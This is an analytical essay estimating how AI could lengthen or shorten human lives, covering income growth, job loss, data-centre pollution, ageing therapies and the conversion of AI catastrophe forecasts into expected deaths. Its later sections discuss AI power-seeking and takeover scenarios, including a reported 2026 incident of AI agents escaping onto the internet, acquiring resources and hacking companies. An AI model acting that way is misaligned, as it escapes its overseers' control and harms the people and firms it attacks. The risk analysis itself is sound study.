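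Furman still expects AI to matter more in future. In a July interview (冯 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*), he predicted that productivity growth would rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. He thought AI might have added half a percentage point in total since 2019. On the assumptions above, that would add about three days to life expectancy in a rich country.

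Under Furman's forecast, incomes after 30 years would be 34% higher than otherwise. That would add about five months to life expectancy in a rich country, and about a year in a poor country with the same extra growth. If incomes grew 10% a year for 30 years, they would end up about 11 times as high as with 1.5% growth. Life expectancy in a rich country would still rise by only about 3.5 years, and probably by less, because the curve relating life expectancy to income keeps getting flatter.

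Part of this gain overlaps with the gains from drugs and diagnosis, since people in rich countries live longer partly because they can pay for better care. Income also has value apart from its effect on lifespan, and some welfare models trade it off against survival.

### Workers who lose their jobs

Losing a long-held job can shorten a person's life considerably. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) studied men in Pennsylvania who had the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. It counted a man as displaced if he left that employer between 1980 and 1986 and the firm's workforce had shrunk by at least 30% from its peak. It then used Social Security records to compare deaths among the displaced men with deaths among similar men who hadn't been displaced.

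Men's death rates were 50–100% higher than expected in the year after they were displaced from their jobs, and still 10–15% higher twenty years later. If that later increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Under Gompertz's law, with death rates doubling every 8 years of age, a 10–15% increase shortens life by nearly the same amount, 1.1 to 1.6 years. Men displaced close to retirement lost little life expectancy.

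Firms might have laid off their least healthy workers first, which would make job loss look more dangerous than it is. To check, Sullivan and von Wachter compared whole firms, including the workers who stayed, and got consistent results. Displaced men's long-run earnings fell by 15–20%, and the usual link between earnings and mortality could account for half to three-quarters of the extra deaths. If lower earnings are the cause, replacing some of the lost income would prevent some of these deaths.

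The men in the study lost stable jobs during a severe recession, in a state that was hit especially hard. Sullivan and von Wachter accept that their figures may overstate the average effect. European studies have had mixed results, perhaps because workers who lose their jobs there often lose less income and keep their health insurance.

Job loss can also raise mortality among workers' spouses. *In Sickness and in Health*, by Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, found 1,100 extra deaths for every 100,000 men displaced, 40% of them among the men's spouses. It found no such effect when women lost their jobs.

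AI might also prevent young people from getting a first job. Schwandt and von Wachter found in *Socioeconomic Decline and Death* that Americans who started work during the early 1980s recession had higher death rates from their late thirties, and that the gap widened until age 50. If AI is now doing similar harm to people in their early twenties, the effect won't appear in death statistics until around 2040.

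### Why deaths fell in the Great Recession

Losing a job raises a person's risk of death, yet American death rates fell most where the Great Recession of 2007–2009 destroyed the most jobs. Finkelstein and colleagues compared 741 local labour markets and found that the death rate fell by 0.5% for each percentage point that unemployment rose. Unemployment rose by 4.6 points nationally, which implies a 2.3% fall in the death rate lasting at least ten years, though the later estimates are less precise. This is equivalent to an extra year of life for one in 25 people aged 55. Only 27% of experts had predicted a fall.

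Both findings can be true because they concern different people. A hypothetical town of 100,000 would have 890 deaths in a normal year at Northern America's average rate. Suppose half the residents are in the labour force and 4.6% of those, or 2,300 people, lose their jobs. At a typical 50-year-old's death rate of 0.39%, nine of them would normally die in a year, so doubling their risk adds nine deaths. But a 2.3% fall in the town's death rate means 20 fewer deaths overall, so there must be 29 fewer among everyone else.

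About three-quarters of the prevented deaths were among people aged 65 or over, few of whom had jobs to lose. Factories, power plants and traffic pollute less in a recession, and the cleaner air explains at least a fifth of the fall in deaths and possibly all of it. The comparison between places can't detect harm that affected the whole country equally, such as stress from the stock market crash.

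The effect of job loss on mortality also depends on the type of job. *Trading Goods for Lives* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi, 2026) studied the 1994 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. In areas with average exposure to Mexican competition, death rates were 0.68% higher over the next 15 years. A one-percentage-point drop in the share of people with jobs raised deaths by about 1.5% when trade caused it, but lowered them by about 0.5% when a recession did. The main difference was that trade mostly eliminated manufacturing jobs. Even during the Great Recession, losing manufacturing jobs raised local death rates, while losing other jobs lowered them.

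By that pattern, AI that replaced office workers would reduce deaths, but the pattern may not hold for AI. Recessions save lives largely because the economy produces less, whereas AI could replace workers while output and pollution grow. Nobody knows why manufacturing is different. If the reason is that factory jobs rarely come back, losing office jobs to AI could have the same effect. So far there is little to measure, since Carollo and colleagues found only small and mixed effects on employment.

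### Air pollution from data centres

The best-known estimate of deaths from data-centre pollution comes from *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), first released as *The Unpaid Toll*. It attributes 433 US deaths in 2023 to data centres, with a range of 320 to 546. For 2028 it projects 705 deaths if demand grows slowly and 1,262 if it grows quickly. These figures cover all data centres, including those that don't run AI.

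Their method has four steps:

1. Work out what share of each region's electricity data centres use.
2. Attribute the same share of power-plant emissions to them, and add emissions from their backup diesel generators.
3. Use COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency, to estimate how much pollution reaches each county.
4. Convert the pollution into deaths. Each extra microgram of fine particles per cubic metre of air raises death rates by about 0.6–1.1%.

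Power plants account for 401 of the 433 deaths. Nobody can identify the people who died, because the number comes entirely from a model.

Mytton, in *Overestimating data center public health costs*, considers the estimates too high and calls press coverage of them "quite alarmist". Han and colleagues themselves describe the national effect as modest, at 1.3% of the health costs of burning fuel in power plants, factories and buildings. They also warn that COBRA's emissions data reflect 2018 regulations. Attributing average emissions to data centres could understate the toll if extra demand keeps an old coal plant open, or overstate it if that demand leads to new solar farms.

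*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) uses newer data and a different pollution model. It calculates electricity use in 2025 for each of about 2,800 data centres and puts the damage from local air pollution at $4.6 billion. At about $10 million per death, that is roughly 460 deaths. Per unit of electricity, this is about a quarter fewer deaths than Han and colleagues found. Greenhouse gases add another $20 billion of damage, most of which will occur later and in other countries. If AI accounts for about 15% of data centres' electricity, as Muller assumes, it would be responsible for about 70 of the deaths, and its share of the electricity is rising.

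Neither study covers the gas turbines that some companies now install at their data centres to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The largest known example powers Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data centre near Memphis. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used data from two satellites to show that nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about half as the number of turbines grew. It estimates that the pollution causes 4.4 deaths a year, or 8.5 using more recent research on how particles affect health. Mississippi authorised the turbines, but 82% of the estimated deaths are in other states.

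By mid-2026, American developers were planning 189 gigawatts of gas power for data centres, more than 100 times the capacity of those turbines. If companies built all of it and it polluted as much per gigawatt as those turbines do, it would cause about 550 deaths a year. Most of these deaths would be preventable, because nearly all the harm at Colossus 2 comes from turbines without catalytic filters. Over 30 years, the benefits of fitting filters to new turbines are about one and a half times the cost.

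### The size of each effect

The table converts these estimates into years of life, averaged over the group in each row. One end of the income range assumes that income has no causal effect on mortality, and the other assumes that the whole association is causal.

| Effect | Assumption | Years per person |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income, rich country | One extra point of growth a year for 30 years | 0 to +0.8 |
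| Higher income, poor country | The same | 0 to +2.1 |
| Job loss, averaged over all workers | 5% of workers displaced at about age 40 | −0.05 to −0.08 |
| Job loss, averaged over everyone in the area | From a fall in deaths like the Great Recession's to a lifelong rise like that after the trade agreement | +0.04 to −0.08 |
| Data-centre pollution, United States | 433 to 1,262 deaths a year for 80 years, each costing 10 years of life | −0.001 to −0.003 |

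Pollution certainly shortens lives, but by only about 9 to 26 hours per American over a lifetime. Job displacement very probably shortens the lives of the workers it affects. Higher income very probably lengthens lives in poor countries if it reaches the people who need it.

The evidence is too uncertain to show whether job losses raise or lower deaths across the whole population, or whether growth in rich countries raises or lowers them in the short run. Furman estimates that the AI boom has lowered American unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If booms raise deaths as much as recessions reduce them, the boom would cause about 4,500 extra deaths a year, several times the number caused by data-centre pollution. But the recession study measured local downturns, and a national boom driven by imported computer chips may not pollute the air in the same way.

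## What changes if ageing becomes treatable

An estimate of AI's effect on lifespan depends more on whether medicine can stop ageing than on all the gains described so far. Eliminating cancer would add about three years to the average American life, and ending road deaths about five months worldwide. Stopping ageing in early adulthood would add more than a thousand years. Bostrom's break-even risk falls from 97% to 33% in his cautious case, where ageing stays untreated.

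### Lower death rates or slower ageing

Under Gompertz's law, the risk of dying doubles with about every 8 years of age. Curing one disease lowers that risk by roughly the same proportion at every age, but the risk still doubles just as fast. A treatment for ageing would make it rise more slowly. S. Jay Olshansky, who studies longevity at the University of Illinois Chicago, compares treating diseases one by one to a game of Whac-a-Mole in which the moles come up faster as people get older. In *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, Blagosklonny (2021) argues that treating single diseases lets people live longer while ill, whereas slowing ageing postpones the diseases.

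The table shows both kinds of change for a 50-year-old with the American death rate of 0.39% a year. The figures are rough, but the 31 years in the first row are close to the 32 in the official life table.

| Change from age 50 onwards | Yearly death rate at 90 | Average years left at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the rate doubles every 8 years) | 12.5% | 31 |
| Death rates fall by half at every age | 6.2% | 38 |
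| Death rates fall by 90% at every age | 1.2% | 56 |
| The rate doubles every 16 years | 2.2% | 48 |
| The rate doubles every 32 years | 0.9% | 72 |
| The rate stays at 0.39% | 0.39% | 257 |
| The rate drops to 0.07% and stays there | 0.07% | 1,400 |

Halving death rates adds 7 years to expected lifespan, and halving the speed at which they rise with age adds 17. Slowing the rise to a quarter of its present speed adds only about 41 years, so gaining centuries of life requires ageing to stop almost completely.

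### Where the 1,400 years come from

Bostrom estimates a life expectancy of 1,400 years by assuming that the death rate stays at 0.07% a year throughout life. Rates for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries range from 0.05% to 0.08%, which would give 2,000 and 1,250 years respectively. At 0.07%, about 7% of people would die in the first century and half within 990 years. Bostrom calls the estimate conservative because most deaths at that age have external causes, such as accidents, and superintelligence could prevent some of those too.

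The figure holds only if the treatment stops ageing in every vital organ and keeps it stopped. If the death rate started at 0.07% but doubled every 100 years, people would live about 290 years on average. The treatment must also undo existing damage. Stopping ageing in 70-year-olds without making them younger would leave them with a death rate of nearly 2% a year, so they would live roughly 55 more years on average.

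An expected lifespan of 1,400 years also requires other dangers to stay rare for centuries. A 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone shortens expected lifespan by only 1.3 years today, but would cut 1,400 years to about 590. Everyone would also have to get the treatment. If half the world never did, the average would be about 720 years. Bostrom's paper assumes that superintelligence could develop such therapies and cites other works, including an essay by Dario Amodei, for the reasons.

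### The case for fast progress

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a hypothetical AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. It would design and direct experiments as well as analyse data. Amodei guesses that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, that are made about once a year. Scientists could often have made these discoveries sooner. For example, they had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes.

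He concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that it could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others.

Amodei predicts that human lifespan could double to 150. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, so he thinks another doubling in a "compressed 21st century" would continue the trend. He repeated the forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos, saying a doubling in five to ten years was "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

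The trend gives this forecast little support. The earlier doubling came largely from preventing deaths among children and young adults, and rich countries have few of those left to prevent. The UN's projections imply that death rates will fall by about 1.2% a year. A century at that pace would cut them by 70% and add about 14 years of life. For the average 50-year-old to reach 150, death rates would have to double about every 60 years of age instead of every 8. Amodei is therefore assuming that scientists working without AI would learn to slow ageing drastically within a century. He acknowledges in a footnote that slowing ageing is biologically different from curing diseases, but says he is relying on the long-run trend.

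Animal experiments better support the idea that ageing is treatable. Silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*. Amodei cites drugs that raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%. The same percentage increase would raise American life expectancy to 99–119 years, well short of 150.

People alive now might not need a complete treatment straight away. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) discusses the possibility that therapies could improve faster than the people using them age. Under Gompertz's law, a person's risk of death rises by about 9% with each year of age, so death rates at every age would have to fall by 8.3% a year to cancel this out, about seven times as fast as the UN projects. A tenfold acceleration would be enough, but it would use up a century of ordinary progress in ten years. After that, risks would rise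 again unless discoveries kept coming at the same speed. Amodei thinks most people alive today might reach this escape velocity, though he says there is no guarantee that biology allows it.

### The case against

Life expectancy in the longest-lived countries is rising more slowly than it used to. The best-known evidence is a 2024 study in *Nature Aging* by Olshansky and three colleagues, which covered eight of the longest-lived countries, plus Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. For most of the 20th century, life expectancy in developed countries rose by about three years per decade (Scientific American, *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*). Since 1990, the longest-lived populations have gained only about six and a half years in total (Neuroscience News, *Life Expectancy Growth Slows, Focus Turns to Healthier Aging*). Even in Hong Kong, only 12.8% of girls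 and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 are expected to reach 100.

Olshansky and colleagues also calculated how far death rates would have to fall to add a year to life expectancy, as reported in *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on lifespan.io. Death rates would have to fall by 9.5% for men's life expectancy to rise from 82 to 83, and by 20.3% for women's to rise from 88 to 89. The men's figure is close to the 8.3% that Gompertz's law implies, but the women's is more than twice as high, which the law doesn't explain. A life expectancy of 110 would require a cure for most of today's major causes of death.

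A later study reached a similar conclusion by following people born in the same year. Life expectancy rose by two and a half to three and a half months with each birth year from 1939 to 2000, down from five and a half months for earlier generations (Max Planck Society, *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly*, 2025). But HealthDay reports that more than half of this slowdown came from trends in deaths under the age of five, so the slowdown is weak evidence about ageing.

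The main reply to Olshansky is that nobody was treating ageing in those decades. William Mair, a Harvard biologist of ageing, accepts the findings but says that past data can't show whether a new kind of medicine would break the limit (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now*, 2024). De Grey complains that the paper's title calls breakthroughs "implausible" but the paper gives no reason to think so. Olshansky and colleagues write that the limits "are not brick walls". They claim that radical life extension is implausible this century unless medicine can slow ageing itself, and they regard whether it can as untested.

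The slowdown is good evidence against extending the 20th-century trend, as Amodei does to reach 150, but weak evidence about Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, which depends on treatments that didn't exist during the period studied.

### Why trials of ageing are slow

A drug that slows ageing prevents few deaths at first. If it halved the speed of ageing in 70-year-olds, so that their death rate doubled every 16 years instead of every 8, it would prevent about 2% of deaths in the first year, 11% over five years and 21% over ten. A trial would need about 3,200 deaths, and so roughly 30,000 participants, to have a 90% chance of detecting the five-year difference. Showing that the drug worked over a whole adult life would take most of a century.

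Rejuvenation would be much quicker to detect. If a treatment gave 70-year-olds the death rate of 50-year-olds, their deaths would fall by nearly 80% at once, and a trial of about 2,500 people could detect the drop within a year. This supports Amodei's argument that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. But a one-year trial couldn't show whether the benefit lasts or whether the treatment causes cancer a decade later.

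Researchers could avoid waiting for deaths if they could reliably measure how fast a person is ageing. Ageing clocks estimate biological age from proteins or other molecules in the body. In a trial of rentosertib for lung disease, six protein clocks showed signs that patients on the drug had become biologically younger (Garth, 2026, *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*). The drug may have slowed ageing, or treating the disease may itself have changed the proteins that the clocks measure. Telling these explanations apart would require a trial in people without lung disease.

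Amodei suspects that the most important thing the field lacks is a reliable marker of ageing. Drugs designed to improve the reading on an ageing clock could do so without lengthening life. To rule this out, researchers would need at least one long trial showing that people whose readings improve also live longer. Amodei adds that scientists might double the human lifespan within ten years without yet knowing it.

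### Evidence in people by late 2026

The first trial of partial reprogramming in people began in April 2026, when a doctor injected the gene therapy ER-100 into one eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma (National Geographic, *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?*, 2026). In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. Partial reprogramming switches on only some of these genes for a limited time, so that old cells regain features of young ones but keep their specialised function.

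ER-100 uses three of the four genes and leaves out c-Myc, the one most closely linked to cancer (Griffin, 2026, *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean*). A harmless virus carries the genes into eye cells, where they are active only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline. Life Biosciences, the company behind the trial, plans to treat up to 18 people, 12 with glaucoma and 6 with a condition in which the optic nerve suddenly loses its blood supply.

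In October the company reported on the first three patients, who had received the lowest dose. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reports that the treatment appeared safe and that two of the patients showed early signs of better vision. These results came only 56 days after the injection. DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) notes that the improvement still has to last once patients stop taking doxycycline. Vision test scores also vary between visits, so changes in two people could be due to chance.

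Restoring sight would be valuable but would add almost nothing to lifespan, and treating a whole body is much harder than treating an eye. Matt Kaeberlein, a longevity researcher, told Ledford (2026, *World-first*) that "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high" and that the eye is a sensible place to start because mistakes there are less likely to kill. The company's chief scientist, Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson, says it is tackling age-related diseases one at a time and hopes to attempt whole-body rejuvenation "someday". *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a cancer biologist, expresses doubt that anyone can reprogramme all of an adult's cells without serious side effects.

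The evidence for drugs that slow ageing comes mostly from animals. Blagosklonny notes that rapamycin, which doctors use to suppress the immune system after transplants, postpones age-related diseases in animals and lengthens their lives. No trial has shown that it or any other drug does the same in people. AI has contributed little so far. ER-100 grew out of mouse experiments published in 2020 rather than AI design, and rentosertib, which AI did design, treats lung disease.

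### From superintelligence to treatment

Bostrom's basic model lowers the death rate as soon as superintelligence launches successfully. In practice, the drop would be delayed while AI worked out how to treat ageing, doctors tested the treatment, and factories and clinics made it available to billions of people. Amodei allows about a year for testing and approving a drug that works extremely well, since regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines in nine months. But those vaccines only had to prevent an infection that was spreading quickly, so trials could measure the benefit within weeks.

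One of the few explicit forecasts is *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, a model that a pseudonymous forecaster posted in 2023. It gives an 80% chance that people solve ageing if they survive the arrival of AGI, after an average lag of five years. For an American born in 2001, it puts the overall chance of living to see this at 43%. The forecaster admits to not having thought much about the 80%. The lag follows an exponential distribution, which implies a 50% chance of a solution within three and a half years and only a 2% chance that it takes more than 20. That is far too confident, given how little anyone knows about the problem. A commenter objected that experiments on ageing require waiting for people to age.

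Forecasting markets don't help much either. The platform Manifold has questions on whether particular people who were about 30 in 2023 will live to 100, 150 or 1,000. Traders have little reason to correct a wrong price when they may wait 70 years or more for the answer. Experts also disagree. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to reach 150 had already been born, and both still stand by their positions. They agree that Austad can win only if there is a breakthrough against ageing, probably by the middle of this century.

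The table shows how many people would die during a lag of 5 or 20 years if deaths stayed at 62 million a year. The rows for Americans use the 2024 life table.

| | 5-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths worldwide | 310 million | 1.2 billion |
| As a share of the present population | 3.7% | 15% |
| Chance that an American aged 60 dies before treatment | 5% | 33% |
| Chance at age 70 | 10% | 67% |
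| Chance at age 80 | 27% | 96% |

The 20-year total is probably too low, because the number of deaths a year will rise as the world's population ages. But a treatment wouldn't have saved everyone who died during the lag. Noncommunicable diseases cause about 74% of deaths, or roughly 230 million over 5 years and 920 million over 20. Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% a year would give much higher totals, about 970 million deaths over 5 years and 3.3 billion over 20.

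If everyone who survived the lag then had 1,400 years left, a 5-year lag would reduce the average for people alive today to about 1,350 years, and a 20-year lag would reduce it to about 1,200. If the treatment instead added 20 years per person, the deaths during a 5-year lag would reduce the average gain by less than a year.

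## Turning estimates of AI catastrophe into expected deaths

People who work on AI often quote a "p(doom)", their probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. In September 2026, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic brought these figures to millions of people's attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. But a p(doom) can't be used directly in an estimate of lifespan, because it may refer to a catastrophe that most people survive, or to one that comes after most people alive today have died of old age.

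An estimate of lifespan needs the chance that AI kills the average person in each future year, and the part of that chance that depends on the decision in question. To get there from a quoted p(doom), one has to establish:

1. which event it refers to, such as extinction, loss of human control or mass death
2. the date by which the event would happen
3. what the forecaster assumed, for example that AI progress is rapid
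4. what share of people would die
5. how much of the risk the decision would remove.

### Extinction or disempowerment

The most widely quoted survey figure is the median of 5% reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for the research group AI Impacts, and asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers.

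The survey answer covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and disempowered people could still live long lives. Someone who answers 5% therefore thinks that extinction has a probability of 5% or less, but the survey doesn't show how much less.

Small changes in wording also affect the estimates. Grace and colleagues asked other researchers how likely the same outcome was to result from humans' inability to control advanced AI. The median doubled to 10%, although losing control is just one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. A third version added "within the next 100 years" to the original question, and the median was 5%, the same as with no time limit. Most researchers probably don't have a precise probability in mind.

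Who is asked matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a nearly identical question put to the audience of a Harvard event. The median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who attend a talk on existential risk are likely to be worried already, and this audience answered more than two years after the researchers did.

AI models give much more uniform answers than human researchers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question word for word. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. In 88% of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher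 probabilities. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating what people have written, and their agreement is little evidence that 10% is correct.

Even specialists sometimes confuse human extinction with existential catastrophe, which also includes futures where people survive but civilisation never recovers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six as the probability of extinction by 2100, with about 10 percentage points of it from AI, but Ord was estimating existential catastrophe over the next century. The same paper reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 points from AI. Some of the gap between the two AI figures exists because they are for different events.

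### By what date

*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. This estimate is easier to use than most because it specifies both an event and a time frame.

Converting estimates to yearly rates makes those with different dates comparable. If the yearly hazards up to some date add up to H, the probability of the catastrophe by then is 1 − e^(−H). For a probability of 10%, H is 0.105, which is about 1.05% a year if spread evenly over ten years, or 0.14% a year over the 74 years to 2100. About 0.77% of the world's people now die each year, so on Hubinger's estimate AI would be a greater danger to the average person over the next decade than all other causes of death combined. A 10% risk by 2100, spread evenly, would be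 less than a fifth as dangerous as those other causes.

The main AI Impacts question has no date, so nobody can turn its answers into yearly rates without guessing when respondents expected the catastrophe.

### Under what conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked twice about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of people die within five years. It first asked in a 2022 tournament that compared experts with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the second survey, in May and June 2026, which asked a new panel for separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Slow progress means that AI is only a capable assistant, while rapid progress means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

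| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.1% |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The catastrophe is five times as likely by 2100 under rapid progress as under slow progress. An estimate of the effect of building superintelligence should start from the bottom row, because the slow scenario describes a world without anything close to it. An estimate of the total risk should average the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if rapid progress had a 60% chance and slow progress 40%, the risk by 2100 would be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%.

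Participants in the tournament also estimated the probability of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's result as just "near 3 per cent". It is mainly about a panel from late 2025 whose members anonymously rated catastrophic AI risks up to 2030 in three rounds and read one another's reasons between rounds.

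In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a 2023 follow-up to the tournament, a worried group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much after discussion. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but they expected one of the best they found to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

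The highest of the recent figures, a 75% probability of catastrophe, also depends on the strongest condition. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) takes it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, whether or not anyone dies. The figure applies only to a takeoff at full speed, in which about a year and a half passes between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is equivalent to a hazard of about 7.7% a month. The group has suggested limiting each company to 1% a month, which would compound to 16% for one company over the same 18 months.

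### Arguments for low and high estimates

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Field's survey found that experts fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Many of the experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. People who are already worried have more reason to study the subject, so this lack of knowledge doesn't show that the worried camp is right.

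A well-known argument for taking the risk seriously comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It consists of six claims about the period up to 2070, and Carlsmith gave each a probability in 2021 on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building powerful AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
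| Aligned agents, whose goals match their developers' intentions, are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows into the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these together gives about 5%. Changing both 40% figures to 80% would raise the result to about 20%, so moderate disagreements about each claim can produce very different totals. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%.

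Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the claims about alignment and power. These claims rest on the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with many different goals will seek it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that this is enough to show that agents will seek it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. The argument works only if AI agents care so little about people that they would accept the disempowerment of everyone in order to gain power.

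Thorstad doesn't think anyone has shown that developers will build such agents. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. The AIs known to have learned badly wrong goals were often very simple, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests with them. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

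A different argument for low estimates is that AI agents are still too unreliable to carry out a takeover. Skorburg (2026) makes this argument in *Will AI Harm Us?* but expects the protection to be temporary.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for very high estimates in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers cannot choose the goals that AI systems end up with through training. Many different goals can produce the good behaviour that training rewards, then lead to different behaviour once an AI is powerful enough to have new options. In their view, a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would have uses for the Earth's resources that don't involve people, and people could not stop it or try again. Bostrom describes them as holding that doom is almost certain.

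Yudkowsky and Soares would not find GPT-4o's refusal reassuring, because an AI can understand morality without acting on it. Recent events support this view. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that in 2026 AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet, acquired resources and hacked other companies. Those agents could almost certainly have explained why hacking is wrong. Thorstad's main objection still stands, because breaking into a company is far from disempowering humanity. The incidents make it more likely that misaligned agents would seek power, but they are weaker evidence that a superintelligence would seek total power or get it.

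### How many people a takeover would kill

Some people who take the risk of an AI takeover seriously think many or most people would survive one. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about 50% of people on average and have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction.

Most of the extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate comes from industrial expansion. An AI that didn't care about people at all would eventually kill everyone as a side effect, for example by boiling the oceans with waste heat. But keeping people alive would probably slow its expansion by less than a month, and would use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI that cared even slightly might therefore keep them alive. It might also expect other powerful beings, such as aliens it met later, to reward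 it for sparing humanity.

Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that the AI has at least this slight motivation, and a 20% chance that the motivation would be too weak to matter, for instance because the AI is in a hurry or competing with other AIs. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that people survive the expansion. After allowing for AIs that care a lot about people or don't want to expand quickly, Greenblatt estimates a 15% chance of extinction from this cause.

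The takeover itself is the other main danger, because killing people could help an AI win or keep power. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. An AI might also actively want to kill people, which adds a 4% chance of extinction. In the 75% of cases without extinction, all causes together kill about 35% of people. The expected share killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 50%.

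The total depends mostly on the 85%. One reader estimated at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would have any such motivation, arguing that developers who could make an AI care about people at all would probably have avoided a takeover. Replacing the 85% with 12%, and keeping the 20% chance that the motivation is too weak, gives people about a 10% chance of surviving the expansion. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

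Soares takes the opposite view in *But why would the AI kill us?*, arguing that an AI would have no reason to leave alive clever opponents who might build a rival AI. In a reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, has questioned the common analogy that AI wouldn't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. Grace thinks the main reason people don't trade with ants is that people can't communicate with them, whereas AI could communicate with people.

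If an AI takeover would kill half of all people on average, the AI Futures Project's 75% probability of takeover implies that the expected share of people killed is about 38%. If a takeover would nearly always kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the expected share is close to 75%.

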